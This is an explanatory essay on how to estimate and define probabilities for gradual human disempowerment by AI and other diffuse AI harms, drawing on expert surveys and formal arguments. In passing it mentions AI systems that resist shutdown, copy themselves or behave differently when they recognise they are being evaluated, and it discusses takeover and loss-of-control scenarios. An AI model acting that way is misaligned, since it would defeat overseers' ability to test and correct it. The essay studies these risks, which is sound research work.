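# Estimating and justifying probabilities for gradual disempowerment and other diffuse AI harms

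## What are slow, diffuse AI harms, and why are they hard to test?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. In the more familiar AI takeover scenario, a very capable system seizes control quickly. Gradual disempowerment is one of several diffuse harms that people fear from AI. A diffuse harm spreads over many people, channels and years, and no single event marks it. Other examples are the loss of professional skills and the weakening of a society's shared knowledge. It is difficult to estimate how likely such harms are, mainly because nobody can try them out in advance.

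An invented case shows how influence might pass to AI. A trading firm buys an AI system that trades better than its staff, and profits rise. Its rivals buy similar systems, because those that hold back lose clients. Some years later, one firm's board changes direction against the system's advice. The share price falls because the system's strategy was better, and the board does not try again. Meanwhile, the market is too fast and complicated for the regulator's staff to follow, so the regulator also takes AI advice, at first on how to interpret the market and later on how to write the rules. Everyone acts sensibly, but by the end it is hard to name a person who could still change the market's course. Most of this story comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The regulator's part extends a suggestion by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues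 (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the law is.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, starting from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want. They call this "alignment", even though it is incomplete, and leave aside whether the systems are also just. Nothing guarantees that this alignment will last. Markets have sustained human trafficking, and states have turned on their own citizens.

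People keep the economy, the state and culture in line with human interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Firms therefore have to sell to people and hire them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order. Ideas depend on people too, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them.

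The third claim is that this protection weakens once AI can supply the labour and the thinking. A strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute for the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses less by ignoring its voters. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. This evidence supports the claim only partly, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and police, and the claim is about states that would not. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

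They add that some institutions already reward results that are bad for people, and that AI would help them get those results more efficiently. For instance, media companies use automated testing and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive. More capable systems could search for human weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.

The fifth claim is meant to answer the objection that institutions check one another, with the state regulating the market and public opinion restraining the state. Influence between institutions can be harmful as easily as helpful. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on a state that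 no longer depends on their taxes, which removes an old source of democratic accountability.

If all these systems drift in the same direction, people end up disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues define this as being unable to command resources meaningfully or influence outcomes. In the milder version, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Any probability estimate depends on which of these outcomes it includes, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence.

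Competition is a major part of the argument because it explains why people might see the problem and still not stop. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that does not, and a country that forgoes AI may fall behind its neighbours. This pressure could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued, economically important work will drift away from those values too.

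### Accumulating risks and smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), an earlier account with a different ending, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt catastrophe, such as one caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, though their combined effect may be irreversible. She uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to show how the disruptions might combine. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and attacks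 on power grids and communication networks are growing more sophisticated.

Kasirzadeh's path ends with a visible crash, while the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never have one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a historical parallel that fits Kasirzadeh's version better because it had a slow build-up and then a sudden trigger. Automated trading spread through financial markets over years. On 6 May 2010, a single large sell order set off a chain of automated selling. Leading US share indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in value temporarily disappeared. The market recovered the same day, so the episode is little evidence about whether such harms would be permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback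 that makes matters worse and leave out how people would resist.

Researchers can already measure some smaller diffuse harms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without assistance was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users. This is roughly a million people, based on the report's figure of about 490,000 people for 0.07% of weekly users.

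Harm to shared knowledge is harder to measure. One study in the review found that writing with a chatbot shifted both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions towards those the model suggested. The effect on a single essay hardly matters, but nobody knows what happens when a large part of a population writes with the same few models, and studying individual writers could not settle that question.

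### Why nobody can run the experiment

Dangerous capabilities are much easier to test than diffuse harms because researchers have a definite object to examine. If a developer worries that its model could help novices plan a biological attack, it can recruit volunteers, give the model to some of them and compare their plans with those of the rest. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe such "uplift studies" in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An uplift study has a control group and an outcome that the researchers fix beforehand, and another laboratory can repeat it. However, some models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks one.

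The causal structure also differs. Chin classes biological and similar weapons risks as intentional and linear, with one agent using a capable model to do harm through steps that follow in order. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and non-linear, and involves many agents at once. In the trading story, testing any one of the AI systems would have shown that it gave good advice.

There is also only one world society, so no control group exists. Comparing countries with different levels of AI use is a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues report in the Safety Report that over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, against under 10% in many lower-income economies. But these countries differ in many other ways, and a country that adopts little AI still feels the effects of adoption elsewhere through trade and competition.

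Delay also makes these harms hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for educated citizens helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations. If the link between being needed and having rights took that long to form, its decay might also take a long time to show. AI could speed up the process, but a study lasting a few years could still end before the effect appeared.

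The gains also tend to arrive before the losses. The trading firm succeeds with AI at first, and its rivals copy it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. An economist with data only from the early stage would see wages rising and have no statistical reason to expect the collapse.

Existing measures can become less reliable as the systems they measure change. Economic output has been a tolerable guide to human welfare partly because people did most of the buying. If AI-run businesses came to trade mainly with one another, output could grow rapidly while indicating little about how people live. Voter turnout has the same problem, since citizens could keep voting at the same rate while elections decided less and less. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, such as the fraction of major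 corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they concede that many of these institutions have no external reference point.

The most awkward obstacle is that people's preferences may change, which could make surveys an unreliable test of whether institutions serve them. Culture shapes what people want as well as expressing it, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the medium in which people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If AI-made culture led people to care less about having a say, they might report being content even as they lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That seems right, but researchers would then have to define welfare without relying on what people say they want.

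Slow harms can still be detected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority, and suggests that studying the same systems over time might reveal these losses sooner. The Singapore Consensus cites an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum that found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. But that analysis relied on people noticing their own dependence and writing about it, and people may not notice that they are losing political influence.

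### What a probability can mean without an experiment

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost, meaning probability multiplied by consequence. If a medical chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of consultations and the average claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The 1% could come from counting past consultations, but there are no past cases of gradual disempowerment from which to estimate its probability in the same way.

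Any probability given for such a harm therefore has to be a subjective probability, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an economist can give a recession next year a probability of 0.3, even though next year will happen only once.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days when she gave a 20% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known results, so it can't be done with one forecast about the next fifty years.

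A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequency of an outcome among them can guide an estimate. To estimate a new restaurant's chance of surviving its first year, one can look at what share of comparable restaurants did. For AI, the estimate depends heavily on which class is chosen. Comparison with past labour-saving technologies suggests that people will find new roles, while comparison with rentier states suggests that accountability will weaken.

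Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. The result of a coin toss is a matter of chance beforehand, but once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the only remaining uncertainty is epistemic. Much of the uncertainty about gradual disempowerment is also epistemic, because nobody knows how far political rights depend on the state's need for its people, and better evidence could in principle reduce that uncertainty. Kasirzadeh notes that statistical models and subjective probabilities make risk estimates look structured, but that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and a threat with many aspects is hard to quantify.

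In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call loss-of-control risk assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They see progress because researchers can now measure some precursor abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, but these measurements concern systems that actively escape control. For the gradual route, in which AI accrues economic, cultural and governmental influence, they recommend trying to understand the dynamics but offer no comparable tests. They describe AI's wider effects on society as diffuse and systemic, and therefore very hard to characterise with high confidence.

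The International AI Safety Report distinguishes more sharply between active and "passive" loss of control. Its chapter on loss of control covers active cases, and a footnote sets aside passive ones, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control. Even for the active cases, Bengio and colleagues find wide disagreement among experts about likelihood, a lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation, and too little evidence to tell how today's capabilities would translate into future risk. They return to gradual loss of control in the chapter on human autonomy, where they consider whether individual losses of autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. They regard this as highly speculative for now, and add that empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects "are lacking".

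## What exactly would the probability be a probability of?

A subjective probability has to be about a definite claim, and "gradual disempowerment will happen" is not definite enough. Two people could agree on everything that will happen over the next century and still disagree about whether it amounts to gradual disempowerment. For an estimate to be meaningful, the forecaster has to specify who loses influence, how much, by when, whether the loss is permanent, whether the result is bad, and what the estimate assumes about AI progress and countermeasures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that two figures may differ simply because they concern different circumstances.

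### Who loses influence, and over what

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, but the three senses describe the outcome for people, so they also apply to gradual disempowerment.

Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over others and can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach's power is legitimate and does not disempower them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

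A society could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation across it. Nobody is incapacitated, yet humanity has almost no say in where civilisation as a whole is going. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but stop steering the economy, so they are also disenfranchised but not incapacitated. In the severe outcome, they are both. A forecaster who pictures hungry people will therefore usually give a lower probability than one who pictures comfortable people without a say.

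Bales counts the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. So if one family used AI to rule the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised under this definition, even though about eight billion people would lose their say.

This is a large exception, because many people think that slow disempowerment would end with a few humans in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, argues that the most convincing scenarios either need misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) or end with power concentrated among humans. Kulveit and colleagues agree that concentration is a danger, but think power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, since AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. If they are right, rule by a few owners might be only a stage on the way to rule by AI, and anyone making an estimate still has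 to specify whether that stage counts.

Looking only for AI systems that have gained power could also miss some losses of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from reaching their goals. In the trading story, no system set out to run the market, and possibly nothing was running it by the end.

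The term "disempowerment" is also used for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* examines single conversations with AI assistants and calls a user "situationally disempowered" to the extent that, for example, the user's picture of reality becomes distorted. Researchers can count such conversations, but their frequency is not the probability of a civilisation losing its influence. Millions of people could be misled briefly while courts and elections kept working. People could also see their situation accurately and still be unable to change it.

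### The level of influence and the chance of losing it for good

There is no agreed threshold for how much influence people would have to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that this definition doesn't specify how much potential must be lost. Absolute and relative measures can even move in opposite directions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever thanks to modern tools and digital media, but have little influence over the states around them.

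*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, introduces two quantities that people often confuse. The first, H, is the level of human agency at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). High agency requires that people can, through their institutions, shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but not that they supervise every machine. The scale is only a rough one, with no units, and it does not specify how influence is divided among people.

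The second quantity, Q, is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of agency, either by never losing it or by getting it back, given that a specified hazardous AI process, F, takes place. An example of F is governments handing most of their administration to AI. The probability of permanent loss, given F, is 1 − Q.

H is like a patient's lung function today, and 1 − Q is like the patient's chance of permanent lung damage. A patient with pneumonia can have very poor lung function and recover fully, while a young smoker with excellent lungs may face a high chance of lasting damage. Similarly, a country that hands decisions to AI during a war, with a firm date for taking them back, could have a low H and a high Q. A country where people still overrule AI every day, but are forgetting how to manage without it, could have a high H and a low Q.

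Q is conditional on F, so it does not give the overall risk, which also depends on how likely F is and on any permanent loss that happens without F. Looking at Q alone can therefore mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F has a probability of 50% and 1 − Q is 20%. The chance of permanent loss through F is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Now suppose a new law prevents many of the cases that people would have recovered from anyway. The probability of F falls to 20%, and because the remaining cases are harder to recover from, 1 − Q rises to 40%. The conditional risk has doubled, but the chance of permanent loss through F has fallen to 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

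The same analysis includes a warning for anyone who adds up risks from AI. It divides the total probability of a permanent disaster into two parts:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent disaster, given catastrophe) + P(permanent disaster without catastrophe)

Gradual disempowerment may involve no catastrophe, so it can belong in the last term. An assessor who considers only wars, pandemics and collapses sets that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

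### Why nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent

People lose their influence for good if, after some date, they never recover it. However long the loss has lasted, they might recover it the next year. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines an observer just after a totalitarian regime has used AI to take over the world. The takeover looks permanent, but the observer cannot be certain that it is.

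Computer scientists have worked out which claims of this kind we can settle by observation. In runtime verification, a monitor checks whether a running system meets a requirement. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) sort requirements by what a finite record could show. A single failure refutes "this will always hold", but no finite record can confirm it. A finite record can neither confirm nor refute "from some point on, this will always hold".

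If people had no influence from 2100 to 2300, that would not confirm permanent loss, because they might regain influence in 2301. Regaining it then would not refute permanent loss, because they might lose it for ever in 2400. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) shows that no finite record settles whether something will keep happening for ever, which means that no record can settle the optimistic claim that people will always win their influence back eventually.

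These results assume that the observer knows nothing about how the system works, so anything could happen next. Knowledge of the system can rule out some futures. For example, an observer doesn't need to watch forever to know that an extinct species will not regain power. Arguing for permanence therefore requires explaining why no realistic way to recover remains, and a long record of failure to recover is only part of that explanation.

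The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* extends the argument to estimates made by simulating many futures and counting those in which the loss is permanent. The program that sorts the futures must give an answer after a finite stretch of each one, so it will misclassify some. The proof shows only that the error cannot be zero. The essay's lower limit on the error shrinks as the sorting rule becomes more detailed, and the futures that a sensible rule gets wrong may be very improbable.

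A forecaster can avoid this problem by adding dates to the question. If the claim has only a starting date, as in "people will lose their influence by 2100 and never regain it", one recovery after 2100 would refute it, but nothing could confirm it. Adding an end date, such as 2150, makes the claim fully checkable, because people could then see whether anyone had regained influence since 2100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that an assessor who measures non-recovery by a certain date should report exactly that, and not call it permanence.

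"Influence" also needs an observable substitute. One candidate is whether any of the twenty largest governments has carried out a major policy against the advice of its AI systems in those fifty years. This differs slightly from measuring permanent loss of influence, because it would count a loss that ends in 2160 and miss a permanent one that begins in 2120. It also records whether people used their power rather than whether they had it, so a government that always agreed with the advice would look the same as one that could no longer refuse it. Drills in which a ministry runs for a week without its AI systems would come closer to testing whether people still have that power.

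The end date also affects which harms the estimate can include. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people might be "sort of disempowered" but comfortable for a long time before land or power became scarce. Someone who accepts this account could give a high probability to people losing influence by 2060 and a very low one to their facing hardship by then.

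Greaves discusses another option, which is to define a catastrophe by the expected value it destroys at the time, whatever happens later. A takeover that will very probably last then counts as a catastrophe on the day it happens. But whether a catastrophe has happened now depends on somebody's beliefs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that a forecaster could end up 50% confident of being 90% confident, and suggests fixing a standard, such as what the forecaster would believe after six months of thought. A fixed end date seems better for forecasts that are meant to be checked, because two observers in 2150 could apply it and agree.

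### Whether the result is bad

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* separates the question of whether humans would be disempowered from the question of whether that would make them worse off. Its last premise is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and it acknowledges that people can question this. A reader could reject this premise while accepting all the earlier ones.

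Greaves gives one reason for doing so. The replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were intelligent and could feel. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between losses of influence. They call the loss of economic control an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards hold up. But they write that a culture made mostly by AI and still meant for people is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to correct it if it went wrong. The value of what people lose also depends on who had the influence before. Bales observes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from the loss of democratic control.

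The hardest case is a willing transfer of control. Suppose that AI systems prove honest and competent for decades, and people vote to let them run the economy. Some would count this as a success. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models a person who relies on an AI adviser, offers one way to include that view in a measure. Its index is what the person could have attained alone minus what they can expect when they rely on the adviser. Both are valued by the preferences the person started with, so an adviser cannot lower the index by changing what the person wants. The benefits a benevolent adviser provides do lower it.

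An index like this can show good results even when people have lost their independence. Chin and colleagues consider people in control only if they can also reset their goals. By that test, the vote leaves people in control for as long as they could reverse it. The doubtful case is a transfer that nobody can undo, which binds later generations who never agreed to it. The word "unintentional" in the premise above does not settle the matter, because people in a gradual process may intend every step without intending the result.

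Bales adds that if a large population of AI systems existed and had moral status, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. But this would not mean that people today should want to create that situation.

### What the number takes for granted

A probability can be a forecast of what will happen, including whatever people do to prevent harm, or an estimate of what would happen if AI progressed in a certain way and nobody responded. Bales argues that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue vast goals without limit. But Bales also finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Someone with these views could consistently give disempowerment a high probability under those assumptions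 and a low probability overall.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That supports a high probability of disempowerment if nothing changes. It is weaker evidence for a high unconditional forecast, since people may think of a plan later, and a high conditional probability could prompt them to look for one.

### One set of beliefs, three probabilities

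All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures and sorts them as follows:

- In 800 of them, AI can do nearly all work by 2070. The forecaster assumes that nobody is disempowered in the other 200.
- In half of those 800, which is 400, most people have lost most of their influence by 2100.
- In 250 of those 400, a small group of people holds the power. In the other 150, or 37.5%, no humans hold it.
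- In 40% of those 150, which is 60, humans never regain their influence.
- In a third of those 60, which is 20, the result is bad. In the other 40, people live well under AI systems that treat them well, and the forecaster does not count this as a harm.

| What "gradual disempowerment" means | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most people have lost most of their influence by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
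| All humans have lost most of their influence by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.375 | 15% |
| All humans have lost it by 2100, never regain it, and the result is bad | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.375 × 0.4 × 1/3 | 2% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. If three people each published one of these numbers as the "probability of gradual disempowerment", they would seem to disagree by a factor of twenty.

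Other definitions give other numbers. If the forecaster assumes that AI can do nearly all work by 2070, the 40% becomes 400 out of 800, or 50%. Replacing permanence with a condition that can be checked by a set date also changes the number. Suppose that people regain power after 2150 in 30 of the 150 futures in which no humans hold it. Then "no recovery by 2150" covers 90 futures, or 9%, while permanent loss covers 60, or 6%.

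The 2% leaves out all 250 futures in which a small group rules, so it doesn't cover everything that matters in the 40%. If that rule is permanent and bad in 50 of them, the probability of a permanent and bad loss of influence for most people is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%.

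## What estimates exist, and why do they differ so much?

Few people have published a probability for gradual disempowerment itself. The large expert surveys ask about related outcomes, such as concentration of power, democratic decline or mass death. The published figures range from well under 1% to 80%. Much of that range exists because the questions differ, but some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question after weeks of discussion.

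### Individual estimates

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. People use "doom" loosely, for anything from extinction to a permanent loss of control, and they usually include sudden takeovers as well as slow ones, so readers can't tell from his estimate how much of the 70–80% comes from gradual disempowerment.

A commenter on an online forum put the probability of gradual disempowerment at roughly 40%, but also counted extreme concentration of power among humans. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson considers a narrower outcome, in which all humans lose their influence even though developers have solved alignment. He thinks this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

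Davidson's estimate is a ratio, so it gives a probability only when multiplied by the probability of a misalignment catastrophe. Someone who puts that at 20% would get 2% for Davidson's scenario, and someone who puts it at 5% would get 0.5%. He and the commenter may not disagree. If 36 percentage points of the commenter's 40% were for rule by a few people, only 4 would be left for everyone losing influence, which is close to Davidson's ratio.

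80,000 Hours declines to give a number in its overview, although it treats the problem as worth working on.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

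The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts judged severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The main question from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, began "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is each of the following levels of harm" and then named a risk and the period 2025 to 2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

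They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for power centralization (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With mitigations, the first two fell to about 12% and power centralization fell to 11%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies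 developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

Power centralization is close to the human-led version of disempowerment. The study defines it as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful AI, and so increasing inequality. This definition does not require anyone to lose political rights, and it excludes futures in which AI systems hold the power.

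The meaning of 18% also depends on what "catastrophic" means. The experts used a scale with ten types of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
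| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The bottom row puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as a permanent dictatorship. MIT FutureTech notes that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level any of them reached. A concentration of power that cost workers $100 billion in wages but left every democracy intact would therefore count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

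The experts' written comments show how much the financial threshold could matter. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as catastrophic, even though this could happen in a future that went well overall. Another wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently spreading the $100 billion over the five years. By that reading, a catastrophe is already happening, though few people outside the study would recognise it as one. An expert rating power centralization based part of the "severe" probability on investors' losses if dominant firms drove AI start-ups out of the market.

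So the study supports saying that people who study this risk think it could well do very large damage of some kind within five years, but not that they see an 18% chance of AI-assisted dictatorship by 2030.

#### Loss of agency and overreliance

Two other risks in the study are closer to the diffuse harms in the International AI Safety Report. Loss of human agency covers cases where people delegate key decisions to AI or where AI makes decisions that reduce human control. Overreliance covers trusting AI too much, depending on it emotionally and using it unsafely.

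With pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, and only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The averages for loss of agency and overreliance must therefore lie between 5% and about 10%. One expert on loss of agency gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in", which inexpensive controls seldom address. These figures come from one person, but few other estimates are explicitly about gradual disempowerment.

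Overreliance ranked only 20th out of 24 risks by average severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have stood out more, or that experts were weighing concerns the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible for a diffuse harm, because none of the scale's ten types of harm is a loss of skill or independence. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described a gradual erosion of judgement that would be extremely difficult to reverse, which has no clear place on the scale. Another, who was rating its severity, thought of lawyers submitting briefs with invented content, which could cost $10,000 in a single case, a loss the scale clearly covers.

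#### Why the risks cannot be added up

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the 18 risks are, as well as on the probability of each. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single event, such as a breakdown of government, caused all of them, the chance would be only 10%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They did not ask experts for a joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, AI-driven job losses could contribute to both inequality and power centralization, so adding the two probabilities could count the same future twice.

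### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

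For several questions, forecasters considered more than one scenario for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

One question, on how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian, bears directly on political influence. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5%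 chance that at least three would. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian countries argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

These numbers seem more useful for estimating disempowerment than the Delphi figures, because the outcome is specific and an outside body will measure it. But they concern countries where a human government becomes repressive. If a country kept free elections and a free press while its ministers followed AI advice on everything, the index might still class it as a democracy. Two large democracies could also become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI. The 25% forecast assumes rapid AI progress but includes those cases, so the probability that AI causes the outcome is lower by an unknown amount.

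The panel also estimated the chance of catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk of such catastrophes to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

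This question measures deaths, so it excludes disempowerment that kills nobody. If AI systems ran every government from 2060 onwards and everyone lived comfortably, the forecasters who had predicted no catastrophe would be right. Even the severe outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people struggle to meet their basic needs, would count only if at least 10% of people died within five years. A forecaster could therefore give catastrophe a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment a 50% chance without contradiction.

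The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered less extreme effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expected AI to make people in the United States better at solving problems over the next 20 years. On making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected improvement, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. But about 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 51% of superforecasters.

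These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 68% of experts each think it slightly more likely than not that relationships will suffer, the group's average probability could be close to 50%. Being "better at solving problems" can also mean better with AI or better without it. After AI support arrived, the doctors in the clinical study described earlier became worse at detecting tumours without it, but they might still have done better with it than they ever did alone. Someone who expects the same pattern across society could answer either "better" or "worse".

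### Differences between the questions

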